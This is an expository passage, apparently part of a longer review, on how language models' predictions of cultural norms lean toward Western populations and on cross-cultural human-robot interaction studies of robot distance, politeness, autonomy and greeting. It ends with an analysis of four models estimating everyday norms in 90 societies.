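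France is also a problem for the idea of a single Western norm. DeepSeek-V3.1's French answers were 209 points from France and 60 from the United States. The distance between two points can't be smaller than the difference between their distances from a third, so France and the United States must be at least 149 points apart. That is nearly three times the distance between the model's default and the United States. If a model reflects American expectations, designers in France have reason to object, as do designers in Iran.

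The choice of survey also affects which population a model's answers seem to resemble most. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4's default was closest to Australia and other rich Western countries. In Luther and Brown's test, the United States was the furthest of the six countries from GPT-4. Some of the disagreement may come from how Luther and Brown calculated their scores. They shifted each dimension so that the middle score among their models and prompts was 50, so a model's distance from a country depends partly on which other models were tested. They also reworded several questions to ask about "the average person", although the human respondents had answered for themselves. Given both studies, it is believable that several models lean towards the United States, but the exact distances deserve little weight.

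Other work suggests that models describe Western populations more accurately than non-Western ones when asked about specific countries. Atari told MacAndrew that, in early results from his laboratory, models got the moral values of the United States, Belgium and Germany mostly right and those of Egypt and Turkey systematically wrong. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others. Such errors would be harder for a designer to deal with than a default toward Western norms, because they occur even when the prompt names the country.

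### Models from China and the United States

One reply to the Western-norm view is that companies outside the West now build models too. If models reflect their makers' outlook, a designer in Shanghai could choose a Chinese one. A comparison cited by Plum and colleagues gives this some support. Using another standard set of cultural values, Karinshak and colleagues found that Chinese and American models had much in common, but that each also reflected some biases of its country of origin.

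Luther and Brown, by contrast, found that two DeepSeek models, made by a Chinese company, were closer to the United States than to any other country and further from China than from almost any other. DeepSeek-V3 was 98 points from the United States and 314 from China. Naming China in the prompt reduced the distance from China to 189, still almost twice the 98 points from the United States. Xu and colleagues found a similar result in their companion-robot scenarios, where the Chinese model Qwen was furthest from Chinese-speaking respondents.

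In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated the two possible influences by giving a Chinese and an American model the same eight tasks in both Chinese and English. They ran each combination 100 times, using Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o for text and each company's image generator for the drawing. Psychologists had already used the tasks to show differences between East Asians and North Americans.

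The models did differ, but often in the wrong direction. When sorting words, GPT-4o paired things by their relationship more often than ERNIE did, although this is more typical of East Asians. ERNIE mentioned more objects when describing a scene, as East Asians tend to. When explaining why a colleague kept arriving late, ERNIE gave more weight than GPT-4o to both personal and collective causes, whereas people usually favour one over the other. The image generators came closer to human patterns. When asked to draw a moment of success, the American one showed more excitement and the Chinese one more calm. Chinese prompts shifted explanations slightly towards collective causes, as expected, but English prompts led to longer lists of objects, the opposite of the human pattern.

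This comparison includes only one text model from each country, so it can't show how Chinese and American models differ in general. But it makes it hard to believe that a model simply takes on its developers' culture. Luther and Brown conclude that the training data matter more than the company's nationality, though they did not examine any. Hu and colleagues add that developers everywhere use much the same web text, including text written by other models, and then train their models towards similar ideas of helpfulness.

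That last point suggests a bias that isn't tied to any country. When Hu and colleagues asked ERNIE in English how often it would ideally like to feel various calm, pleasant emotions, it gave the maximum rating in all 100 runs. They attribute this to training on human feedback, which they think masks any cultural leaning with a cheerful assistant's manner. The explanation is unproven, because they did not test the same model before and after that training. If it is right, some predicted preferences may reflect customer-service norms more than Western ones. It would also fit GPT-4's tendency to overrate how much people want a robot to announce its actions.

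### From values to a robot's manners

None of these surveys includes a question about where a robot should stand or whether it should interrupt. A model's views on divorce or respect for authority might be related to its answers about robots, but someone would have to measure the relation. Tao and colleagues make a similar point about their own results. People's answers to values surveys correlate somewhat with their behavior, but that doesn't mean a model's survey answers predict what it will do in another task.

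Tests of etiquette are more directly relevant. Plum and colleagues describe *NormAD*, for which Rao and colleagues wrote about 2,600 short stories reflecting social norms in 75 countries and had models judge whether the behaviour in each was acceptable. The models did significantly worse on stories from non-Western countries. Even when the prompt stated the relevant norm, the best model was right about 82 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent for people. The models were also worse at recognising behaviour that broke a norm than behaviour that followed one, and recognising violations is the more important ability for a robot. These models are old, and today's would very likely score higher, but the gap between Western and other countries fits the Western-norm view. So does the American leaning that Eriksson and colleagues found in models' default answers about everyday norms.

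These tests, however, concern how people treat each other. GPT-4 tended to rate robots and people the same when participants rated them differently, so a model's bias towards Western etiquette between people would not fully explain its errors about robots.

### Who takes part in robot studies

Roboticists could discover any Western tilt in models' predictions about robots by comparing the predictions with the answers of people from many countries, but they seldom have such answers. Psychology has long had the same problem. *WEIRD ICWSM* (2024) cites the best-known estimate, by Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, that 96 per cent of participants in psychological research came from WEIRD societies, which have 12 per cent of the world's people.

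HRI has a similar record. Researchers described 827 studies with human participants in 749 papers from the field's leading conference, published between 2006 and 2022. They gave the location of only 259 studies and the participants' nationality in only 74. Of the 272 locations they named, 203 were in Western countries, including 112 in the United States. Japan came second with 42. Almost all the locations, 268 of them, were in countries with an income per head above the world average.

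Dividing a country's share of the participants by its share of the world's population shows how over- or under-represented it is:

ψ = (participants from the country / all participants) ÷ (country's population / world population)

A value of 1 means that a country has its fair share of participants. Of the 9,977 participants in studies that reported nationalities and numbers, 6,363 were American, which gives the United States a value of about 15. Japan's value is about 8, China's 0.12 and India's 0.1. These values are rough because they depend on fewer than a tenth of the studies, and a single large study can change them considerably.

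Later work is more mixed. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust in robots and virtual characters that people find unsettling, covers the richer parts of the world fairly evenly, with 16 studies that had participants in the United States, 15 in Europe and 12 in Asia, but it names no country in Africa or Latin America. In social robotics research that uses virtual and augmented reality, *A Decade of Human-Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (2026) finds the Global South nearly absent among the researchers and a similar pattern among the participants. Individual studies can be narrower still. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) tested how a robot should show people what it is doing and intends to do. Of its 97 online participants, 67 per cent came from Germany and another 20 per cent from elsewhere in Europe.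 The 139 people who took part in a museum were more varied, but 82 per cent were European.

Roboticists who want to check a model with little effort will reuse studies like these, as Wachowiak and colleagues did with three earlier ones. If the participants and the model share a bias, the check will overstate how well the model predicts everyone else's views. Suppose people in country A rate a robot's interruption at 4 out of 5 on average and people in country B rate it at 2. A study with 90% of its participants from A and 10% from B will report a mean of 3.8. A model that predicts 3.8 will appear to have no error, although its prediction is 1.8 points too high for people in B.

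## How expectations of a robot's distance, politeness and autonomy differ between cultures

A Western bias in a model's predictions does harm only where people elsewhere want something different from a robot. A model that had learned only from Germans would also serve Egyptians if they wanted the same behaviour. Roboticists have compared countries since at least 2005, often with small samples. They have found some differences, but fewer and smaller ones than popular descriptions of national customs would suggest.

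### Distance

In 1966 the anthropologist Edward Hall described zones of personal space that suit different relationships and occasions. He also distinguished high-contact cultures, where people stand close together, from low-contact ones. People mostly keep to Hall's zones with robots too. Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017), in *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots*, cite a study in which people preferred a robot that stayed out of the innermost, intimate zone. Even if everyone shares that preference, people in different countries could still differ on how far outside that zone a robot should stop.

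Eresha, Häring and colleagues (2013), in *Investigating the influence of culture on proxemic behaviors for humanoid robots*, studied expectations of distance with 12 Arab and 12 German participants. Each group had six men and six women, and the groups' average heights were within a centimetre of each other. The robots were Naos, which are humanoids 56 cm tall. They were switched on but didn't move or speak. In one task, participants imagined two robots having a friendly chat and placed the second robot where it seemed comfortable. In the other, they placed the second robot and then positioned themselves as if joining the conversation.

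| Average distance (standard deviation), in cm | Arab participants | German participants |
|---|---|---|
| Robot to robot, nobody else present | 39.8 (8.3) | 42.3 (8.2) |
| Robot to robot, with the participant joining in | 60.2 (18.6) | 59.1 (17.7) |
| Participant to robot | 65.8 (19.7) | 85.6 (26.3) |

The Germans stood about 20 cm further from the robots than the other group did, which fits earlier findings on conversations between people. But both groups spaced the robots almost identically, and moved them about 20 cm further apart when a person joined. Eresha and colleagues had expected the Germans to spread the robots out more, and suggest that neither group thought of the robots as members of its own culture.

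Distances between people would have been a poor guide to how far participants stood from the robots. Eresha and colleagues cite an ideal conversational distance of about 25 cm for two Arabs and an average of about 51 cm for European Americans. A robot that stopped 25 cm from the Arab participants would have been about 40 cm closer than they chose to stand. The pattern of distances carried over from people to robots, but the distances themselves did not. The robots' small size may be one reason.

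Dividing the gap between the groups by the typical variation within them gives its standardised size:

d = (85.6 − 65.8) / 23.2 = 0.85

That is a large effect by the usual conventions, but a sample of 24 is too small to estimate it precisely. Eresha and colleagues report it as significant at p < 0.01, from an analysis that covered all three kinds of distance. Comparing only the two averages in the last row gives a p-value just under 0.05 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from almost 0 to about 40 cm.

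Even if the gap really is 20 cm, the groups overlap a great deal. If distances in each group follow a bell curve with the published averages and standard deviations, a randomly chosen Arab participant would stand further away than a randomly chosen German one about 27 per cent of the time. Under the same assumption, a robot that stopped 76 cm from everyone, halfway between the averages, would miss a person's preferred distance by 20 cm on average. A robot that used the average for each person's group would still miss by about 18 cm.

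The researchers then had the robots approach most of the same people. Two Naos talked to each other in gibberish, noticed the participant, walked over and stopped 65 or 85 cm away. Each participant saw both versions. Half of each group preferred the closer robots and half the more distant ones, so nationality made no difference overall.

Half of the participants didn't notice that the distance changed. Some were too unsettled to care, and two Germans thought the robots were planning to attack them. Among those who did notice, five of six Arabs preferred the closer version. Of seven Germans, four preferred the more distant version, two preferred the closer one and one preferred neither. Nine of the twelve participants with a preference therefore chose the distance typical of their own group. If they had chosen at random, nine or more would have done so about 7% of the time. Eresha and colleagues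 describe this as a tendency and say that the data do not confirm their assumption.

In a much larger study, *The Influence Of Demographic Variation On The Perception Of Industrial Robot Movements* (Hostettler, 2024), 930 people watched five pairs of videos of an industrial robot arm and chose the movement they preferred in each pair. All spoke English as their first language, and 644 were in Europe, 182 in Africa and 104 in North America. In one pair, the arm moved either straight towards the viewer or in from the side.

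Europeans' odds of preferring the straight approach were 0.70 times those of Africans. About 46 per cent of the African participants preferred it, so the ratio implies a share of about 37 per cent among the Europeans. Most participants in both groups wanted the arm to come from the side. The result is only just significant (p = 0.047), and the statistical model it comes from was not significant as a whole.

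The largest difference between continents concerned smoothness. North Americans' odds of preferring a nervous, jerky movement were 0.44 times those of Africans, and Europeans' odds were 0.36 times those of Africans. But most people in every group preferred the smooth movement. Location had no significant effect on preferences about speed, rotation or range of movement. The majority preference differed between groups only on speed, with about 57 per cent of men preferring the fast arm and 57 per cent of women the slow one. Younger and older participants also differed slightly. Location, gender, age, education, experience with robots and affinity for technology together accounted for no more than about 5 per cent of the variation in people's choices for any of the five movements.

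Hostettler's results are good evidence against large differences between continents in how people like a robot arm to move. They are weaker evidence about personal space, because no participant shared a room with the robot.

### Politeness and directness

Researchers have found more consistent cultural differences in how directly people think a robot should give advice. In an art quiz, a robot with an explicit style states its recommendation and might tell someone to change their answer, while a robot with an implicit style only hints and might remark that the other painting looks older.

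Rau, Li and Li (2009), whose experiment Eresha and colleagues summarise, compared Chinese and German users, varying the robot's style and whether it spoke the participant's native language or English. The Chinese participants found the robot more likeable, trustworthy and credible when its style was implicit. The German participants were less likely to accept an implicit robot's recommendations. Wang, Rau and colleagues (2009), in *Responsiveness to robots*, tested only Chinese participants and found them more responsive to robots with an implicit style.

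*When in Rome* (2010) compares what Chinese and American participants thought of a robot and how far they changed their own decisions after hearing its recommendation. Participants were more likely to follow the advice when the robot behaved in ways that were normal in their culture. Bruno and colleagues also describe experiments in which American and Chinese participants trusted a robot more, and worked with it more effectively, when it followed their own culture's norms.

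Averages can hide this kind of difference completely. Suppose that 60 per cent of Chinese participants follow an implicit robot's advice and 40 per cent follow an explicit one's, while the figures for Americans are the other way round. These numbers are invented. If the sample has equal numbers from each country, the two styles come out level at 50 per cent, and so do the two nationalities. A researcher who pooled the participants would conclude that style doesn't matter, and one who compared only the national averages would conclude that nationality doesn't matter either. The difference appears only in the interaction between the two:

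(60 − 40) − (40 − 60) = 40 percentage points

*When in Rome* has the two-by-two design needed to find it. The surveys of robot explanations couldn't find it because they put everyone into one sample.

The experiments on advice agree, but they are not fully independent. Rau worked on at least two of them, and every comparison includes China. They support the claim that Chinese users respond better to hints than German or American users do, but they don't show that people in other non-Western countries share this preference.

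Sanoubari and Young, in *Explicit, Neutral, or Implicit*, extended the comparison to India. They recruited Indian and American participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them a short video of three humanoid robots that either followed or violated cultural norms. Participants then judged how appropriate the robots were for various tasks. Sanoubari and Young report that preferred style was associated with culture for one task, caring for older adults. The preference may therefore depend on the task as well as the country, since someone might want tact from a robot nurse but a plain answer from a robot that gives directions.

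Directness is only part of politeness, since a direct request can still be courteous. Studies of greetings are closer to what people usually mean by courtesy. Trovato and colleagues (2013) studied how Egyptian and Japanese participants reacted to humanoid robots and concluded that adapting a robot to the local culture improves its acceptance. In another study that Bruno and colleagues summarise, Dutch participants met two robots, one adapted to German culture and the other to Japanese culture. The results gave preliminary support to the idea that people accept a robot more readily the closer its manners are to their own. If that holds up, giving a robot German manners would be a smaller mistake with Dutch users than giving it Japanese ones, and a model's prediction that leans toward one culture would do more harm the further the user's culture is from it.

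### Autonomy

It is harder to say how countries differ on whether a robot should act without being asked, refuse an instruction or make a decision for someone, because most of the available evidence is about related questions.

*Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots* (2021) reports a survey of 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. The survey covered the roles, abilities and appearance a robot should have, how emotionally aware and interactive it should be, and people's attitudes towards automation. Preferences differed between cultures and also "within countries with similar cultural backgrounds".

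People's attitudes towards automation give some indication of how much they want machines to do, but not of when they want a robot to ask before acting. Someone who is delighted to hand over the housework may still want the robot to ask before it throws away food, while even people who dislike automation in factories may be glad if a robot calls a doctor without waiting for permission.

In the advice experiments, the robot made a recommendation and the person decided. The results show that a robot's style affects how much people let it influence their decisions, but they don't show whether people in either country would let it decide by itself. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz compared American and Japanese judgements of blame for a robot that had already made a decision. Two populations could agree about how much blame such a robot deserves and still disagree about whether it should have been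 allowed to decide.

Researchers could easily test this directly by showing people in several countries the same everyday scene, such as a robot noticing that its owner has forgotten to take a pill. In different versions, the robot would say nothing, remind the owner, or telephone a relative. People would rate each version, and some would also say what the robot should do if the owner had told it not to interfere. The reminder and the telephone call need separate ratings because the first raises objections about nagging and the second about privacy, and an average attitude to "robot autonomy" would combine the two.

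### Are Japanese people unusually fond of robots?

The best-known claim about culture and robots is that Japanese people like robots more than others do. Some of the ideas behind it come from roboticists. Urakami and Seaborn (2022), in *Nonverbal cues in human-robot interaction*, describe Japanese roboticists who want robots to have *kokoro*, a word covering heart, spirit and mind. Robot makers in Japan often call robots a "third existence", somewhere between living and non-living. This is good evidence of how some Japanese engineers think, but engineers are not a representative sample of the public.

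Surveys of the public show less favourable attitudes. Eresha and colleagues cite two by Bartneck and colleagues, and one by Nomura and colleagues that compared Japan, South Korea and the United States, as finding that attitudes to robots depend on cultural background but are often negative. Countries can therefore differ in how people feel about robots even when there is considerable unease in all of them.

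People's general opinions of robots may also be a poor predictor of how they behave with one. Hostettler's review of earlier work includes an experiment on how people in Italy and Japan adapted to the speed of iCub, a humanoid robot, during a shared task. The two samples did not differ in how they adapted, although general perceptions of robots differ substantially between the countries. The experiment therefore does not support slowing the robot down for Italians on the assumption that they would be warier of it.

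Urakami and Seaborn cite a study in which Japanese and Australian participants differed in how human, alive and intelligent they found the same android. These differences are separate from fondness, since someone can find an android more lifelike but like it less.

The belief that Japanese people are fond of robots conflates people's feelings about robots in general, their impressions of a particular robot and their behaviour near it. General feelings do seem to differ between countries, but that is not enough to show that Japanese people are unusually keen on robots. The iCub result is a reason not to infer how people will behave near a robot from how they feel about robots in general.

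### What a nationality stands for

Nearly all of these comparisons sort people by country, region or language and treat the result as their culture. The practice has some theory behind it. For example, Eresha and colleagues expected Germans to stand further away partly because Germany scores high on individualism in Hofstede's scheme and the Arab world scores low. But a national score is an average over millions of people and was never meant to describe an individual.

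It is also not always clear which group to use. Eresha and colleagues treated Arabs as one group, but the 2021 survey found differences within that kind of group. Hostettler grouped people by continent, and his African participants all spoke English as their first language, which makes them unrepresentative of most of Africa. He also had to leave out Asia because only four of his recruits were there.

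Migrants can be hard to match to a single cultural profile. Bruno and colleagues explain their approach with scenarios, one of which features Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot who moved to Britain when she was 20. Her passport, country of residence and first language could point to different profiles, and none of them would show which customs she has kept.

Hussain, Bhura and colleagues (2026), in *S.E.A.G.R*, built a greeting robot that shows the consequences of using nationality as a proxy. The robot scans a conference badge, looks up the wearer's nationality and chooses a greeting from a table. It bows to Japanese visitors, offers Americans and Germans a handshake, and nods to French and Nigerian visitors. If it can't identify someone, it nods and says hello. The researchers have not tested the design with users, and they acknowledge its weaknesses. A bow from a machine that doesn't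 look human might seem patronising. The table also records how people in a country greet each other, and nobody asked them how they would like a robot to greet them.

The robot starts a greeting when the visitor is between 0.5 and 2.5 metres away. It adapts the gesture, but not this distance, to the visitor's nationality, although Eresha and colleagues had measured a cultural difference in distance.

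Differences within a country are often larger than those between countries. In Eresha and colleagues' first study, the two group averages were each about 10 cm from the midpoint between them, while individuals typically varied by about 23 cm around their own group's average. The share of the total variance that lies between the groups is

10² / (10² + 23²) = 0.16

or about a sixth. The rest is variation among Arabs and among Germans.

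Anxiety may account for some of that variation. Before the second study, participants completed a questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots. Arabs and Germans had nearly the same average score (3.19 and 3.25), but people who went on to prefer the closer robots averaged 2.75, while those who preferred the more distant ones averaged 3.68. The difference held regardless of culture. The researchers ran this analysis only after the main result disappointed them, so it needs repeating with new participants. If the finding holds, a few questions about someone's feelings towards robots would predict their preferred distance better than their nationality would.

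Small samples are another source of uncertainty. A study with 12 people per group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which here is roughly 28 cm. Studies of this size will miss most moderate differences and tend to overestimate those they detect. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with the same reliability takes about 64 people per group. Hostettler reviewed ten studies of how individual differences affect people's views of robot movement and judged that most had too few participants to support general conclusions. Some had also relied on students, who are younger than most people and may be more at ease with technology.

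Although the study had only 24 participants, its null result is still informative. Their placements of two robots on their own varied so little that a true difference of more than about 10 cm between Arabs and Germans is unlikely.

Studies with large samples usually don't use a real robot. Hostettler's participants and those of Sanoubari and Young watched videos, and *Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group* (2014) used an online survey. It is easier to accept a robot 60 cm away when no robot is there. Even in a laboratory, the robot's behavior can change the results. Eresha and colleagues found a clear result with motionless robots, but it disappeared once the robots began to walk and talk.

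Comparisons between languages are also hard to interpret because the words themselves have to change. *Effects of Culture on the Credibility of Robot Speech* (2015), for example, compares English with Arabic. If a robot seems less credible in one language, the cause may be listeners' expectations, the translation or a worse synthetic voice. A partial remedy is to vary the robot's style within each language, as *When in Rome* does within each nationality, and compare the effects of style instead of the overall ratings.

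### Starting from a profile and correcting it

CARESSES, a joint European and Japanese project that began in 2017, tried to build a robot that would assist older people and use knowledge about cultures without treating everyone from a country alike. Bruno and colleagues, who set out the approach, say that such a robot should know a culture's general characteristics, be aware that they take different forms in different individuals, and act accordingly.

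Earlier systems adapted robots to culture in two ways. A bottom-up system learns from individuals and treats a nation as a cluster of people with similar profiles. One such system chose greetings using probabilities from social research, which it updated with a questionnaire after each meeting. The bottom-up approach requires a lot of time or data for every new culture. A top-down system starts with national information such as Hofstede's scores, which is available immediately but doesn't describe the individual.

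CARESSES combines the two. Experts in transcultural nursing, the branch of nursing concerned with patients' cultures, supply the starting knowledge, which includes national scores and more specific information about the user's cultural group. The robot uses this knowledge to make preliminary assumptions, then revises them according to what the user says and does.

With Mrs Christou, the robot uses its knowledge of Greek culture to infer that an older woman may expect a respectful form of address. It asks whether she would prefer to be called Kyria Maria ("Kyria" is Greek for "Mrs"), and she says yes. If she had said no, the robot would have had to drop the assumption, which would have caused little trouble. With Mrs Smith, a retired English schoolteacher, the robot uses personal information. Because she can already use a tablet computer, it asks her to enter the times for her diabetes pills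 on its screen.

A simple statistical version of this idea shows how quickly a correction can outweigh a profile. The robot's new estimate of a person's preferred distance is

estimate = profile average + w × (observed distance − profile average)

where w = s² / (s² + e²). Here s is the standard deviation among people with that profile, and e is the typical error in a single observation of one person. Take the averages that Eresha and colleagues measured, and suppose that e is 10 cm and that a new user settles 60 cm from the robot.

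| Starting profile | Average | s | w | Estimate after one observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 86 cm | 26 cm | 0.87 | 63 cm |
| Arab | 66 cm | 20 cm | 0.80 | 61 cm |

The choice of profile made a difference of 20 cm before the robot had met the user and 2 cm afterwards. If people vary as much within groups as they did in this study, knowing their nationality adds little after the first few minutes for a robot that tracks where they stand.

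The first few minutes can still matter. The robot in the scenario hugs Mrs Christou before it asks her anything. She hugs it back, but a wrong guess about a hug is harder to put right than one about a name. The approach works best when the robot's first move is easy to reverse, which is a reason to open with a question, or from a distance, and leave touch until later. Hussain and colleagues' greeting robot has a similarly cautious fallback, a nod and a few words.

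The correction can also depend on the profile it is meant to correct. In the scenario with a Japanese user, Mrs Yamada, the robot avoids direct questions. It remarks that "it is possible to test the video call with your family", watches her face and sees her smile. The robot has been tactful if she is keen, but a smile can also be a polite way of not saying no. To tell which it is, the robot needs to know how she in particular declines an offer. A robot that relies on hints and facial expressions has more chances to act on consent that nobody gave, so indirectness and autonomy are harder to separate in a home than in an experiment.

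Nursing experts wrote these scenarios to illustrate how the robot should work, so they are not evidence that it does. Hussain and colleagues cite later work by Papadopoulos and colleagues reporting that culturally competent robots improve engagement in care settings. That is encouraging for the project, but a general improvement could come from either the cultural profile or the personal correction. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare the full system with a robot that started from a neutral profile and learned about the individual in the same way.

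### How firm the differences are

| Difference | Groups compared | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese users respond better to implicit advice | China with Germany and with the United States | Several experiments that agree, by overlapping teams |
| Arabs stand closer to a robot than Germans do | Arab and German participants | One experiment with 24 people, and no overall preference once the robots moved |
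| Africans mind a straight approach or jerky movement less | Africa with Europe and North America | One video experiment with 930 people, in which no majority changed |
| Preferred style for a robot that cares for older adults | India and the United States | One online video study |
| Preferred roles, abilities and appearance, and attitude to automation | Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia | One survey of 794 people |

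Only the difference in the first row is close to well supported. A wrong prediction there would also do the clearest practical harm, because people ignored good advice when it came in the wrong style. The 20 cm gap between Arabs and Germans is plausible, since it matches a long record of research on people, but one small study is too little evidence for programming that figure into a robot. For the movements of a robot arm, it is safest to assume that majorities on different continents want much the same thing.

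On autonomy, none of these studies asked people in several countries to judge the same unrequested favour or refusal by a robot. If a model predicted, for example, that Saudis would object more than Germans to a robot that acts on its own initiative, roboticists would have to collect human answers to check the prediction.

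## How accurately models estimate norms in ninety societies

Researchers do have such answers for ordinary human behaviour. Eriksson and colleagues asked four language models to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios, then compared the estimates with ratings from more than 25,000 people. People in every society rated the same scenarios, so the comparison, unlike a survey in one country, can separate the norms that people everywhere share from how particular societies depart from them.

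### The survey

The human ratings come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) describe in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. They created scenarios by combining 15 behaviours, such as arguing, kissing, eating and using a mobile phone, with 10 situations, such as a funeral, a job interview and a bus. Each of the 25,422 participants rated a random selection of the scenarios on a six-step scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate, which the researchers coded from −2.5 to 2.5. The average for one scenario in one society is typically based on ratings from about 54 people.

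Societies largely agreed on everyday norms. In *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), a news item from Mälardalen University in Sweden, Kimmo Eriksson calls this consistency the most striking result. People all over the world think it is wrong to listen to music on headphones at a funeral but fine while walking down the street. Norms varied more between situations than between cultures. This is the best evidence so far for the first half of the shared-norm view, at least for human behaviour.

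Students made up 70 per cent of a society's sample on average, and the average age was 28, so the samples did not represent whole societies. But three measures of values from the same survey, on belief in God, gender equality and freedom of choice, correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with the corresponding measures from nationally representative surveys. The samples therefore seem good enough to show roughly how societies differ, though representative data on everyday norms would be better.

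### Spread and pattern

For each scenario and society, the researchers asked the model to imagine that people from that society had rated the scenario and to estimate their average rating, which makes this a named-group prediction. They ran each prompt five times and averaged the answers. They first found that GPT-5 underestimated the differences between societies, and published a prediction that other models would too. They then tested GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three underestimated the differences.

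For each scenario, the researchers measured spread by dividing the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by that of the survey averages. A ratio below 1 means compression, meaning that the estimates vary less than the survey averages. To measure pattern, the researchers correlated the estimates with the survey averages across societies, also for each scenario. They then averaged both figures over the 150 scenarios.

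| Model | Predicted spread as a share of measured spread | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The high scores in the last column show that, within a typical society, the models ranked the scenarios much as its people did. But a model could score very well on this measure by giving every society the same ratings, because societies agree so closely about which behaviour suits which situation. The other two columns test how well a model captures the differences between societies when the prompt names one, and the results are poor. The models predicted less than half of the measured differences, and their estimates were only weakly related to which societies were stricter or more permissive.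 Depending on the model, between 49 and 66 per cent of scenarios had a correlation below 0.30.

Some of the measured variation is sampling noise, which no model could predict. Correcting for it changes little. The predicted spread becomes 47 to 54 per cent of the measured spread, and the average correlation becomes 0.26 to 0.40.

All four models also rated the scenarios as less acceptable than people did, by an average of 0.19 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.64 points for GPT-5.4.

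### Kissing, flirting and talking

Accuracy varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was nearly the same for the other models.

Eriksson and colleagues traced this to vulgarity. The survey had asked some participants what the main problem would be for someone who disapproved of a behaviour. They could answer that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense, choose "other", or say that nobody would disapprove. The more often people chose "vulgar" over the other two named problems for a behaviour, the better the models predicted which societies would object to it.

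Societies might differ more about vulgar behaviour, which would make the pattern easier to detect, so the researchers held the measured spread constant. The correlation between vulgarity and accuracy was still 0.48 to 0.54. They had published this prediction too before testing the last three models. The corresponding figures for inconsiderateness were close to zero, and those for lacking sense were slightly negative.

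One possible explanation is that people write more openly about cultural differences over kissing than over reading a newspaper, so the training text contains more about them. This is a guess based on only 15 behaviours, and nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data. Another clue comes from the survey paper by Eriksson and colleagues, which found that whether people call something vulgar depends almost entirely on the behaviour, while whether they call it inconsiderate depends largely on the situation. A model that has learned one general fact about a society, such as disapproval of kissing in public, can apply it to parks, buses and restaurants alike. It would need many separate facts to predict how the same people feel about talking in each of those places.

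### Why the estimates bunch together

A designer who learns that a model's predicted differences are half the true size might be tempted to double them. That would usually make things worse. Suppose the designer knows a scenario's worldwide average and has two options: to use it for every society, or to adjust it by the model's predicted differences. If k is the predicted spread as a share of the measured spread and r is the correlation across societies, the squared error of the second option, as a share of the first option's, is

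1 + k² − 2rk

A result of 1 means the model's information about societies was of no use. The figures below use GPT-5's correlations and assume that its average spread also applies to kissing and talking.

| | k | r | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average scenario | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Kissing | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Talking | 0.49 | 0.07 | 1.17 |
| Average scenario, stretched to the full spread | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.46 |

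For a scenario with average figures, the predicted differences between societies would hardly help a designer. For talking, the designer would do better to treat every society alike. The error is smallest when k equals r, so it is reasonable to compress the predicted differences when one knows little about how societies differ. Correcting the spread is useless unless the pattern improves as well.

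Eriksson and colleagues offer two explanations for the compression of differences between societies, and say their analyses can't distinguish between them. The models may have little information about particular societies, or they may have it but the prompts don't bring it out or don't get it expressed in the right numbers. The researchers do rule out a general tendency to give cautious numbers, because the models exaggerated the contrast between good and bad behaviour within each society, spreading their ratings 1.33 to 1.58 times as widely as people did.

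Changing the prompts helped little, which suggests they were not to blame. The compression remained when the prompt asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was in a society, without mentioning survey respondents, and when it used a scale from 0 to 100. Telling GPT-5 that the respondents were university students raised its average correlation with students' ratings only slightly, from 0.28 with the general prompt to 0.30.

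The researchers also repeated the task in local languages for 16 societies and 30 scenarios.

| Model | Spread, English prompt | Spread, local language | Correlation, English prompt | Correlation, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 58% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 72% | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 82% | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 58% | 0.30 | 0.43 |

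These gains in accuracy are real but modest, and they give some support to the idea that models have knowledge that English prompts leave unused. But much of the extra spread between countries may have nothing to do with knowledge. In a smaller test, the researchers asked about each of Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 about the four countries in Turkish, its estimates differed far more between countries than in English but matched the measured differences less well. Using each country's own language nearly doubled the spread of Claude's estimates without bringing them closer to the measured differences.

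Algeria and Saudi Arabia are the cleanest comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the measured differences between the two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic. Designers therefore can't expect a model to distinguish one Arab country from another just because the prompt is in Arabic.

The models were no better at estimating differences over time. For 26 of the societies there are also ratings from 2000 to 2003, so the researchers asked the models what people would have said twenty years ago and compared the implied changes with the measured ones. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got the direction of change right for 46 to 52 per cent of scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 65 per cent. Guessing that every norm had relaxed would have been right for 56 per cent. Without the scenarios about headphones, where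 the change is well documented, only Gemini's estimates still tracked the measured changes.

### Richer and poorer societies

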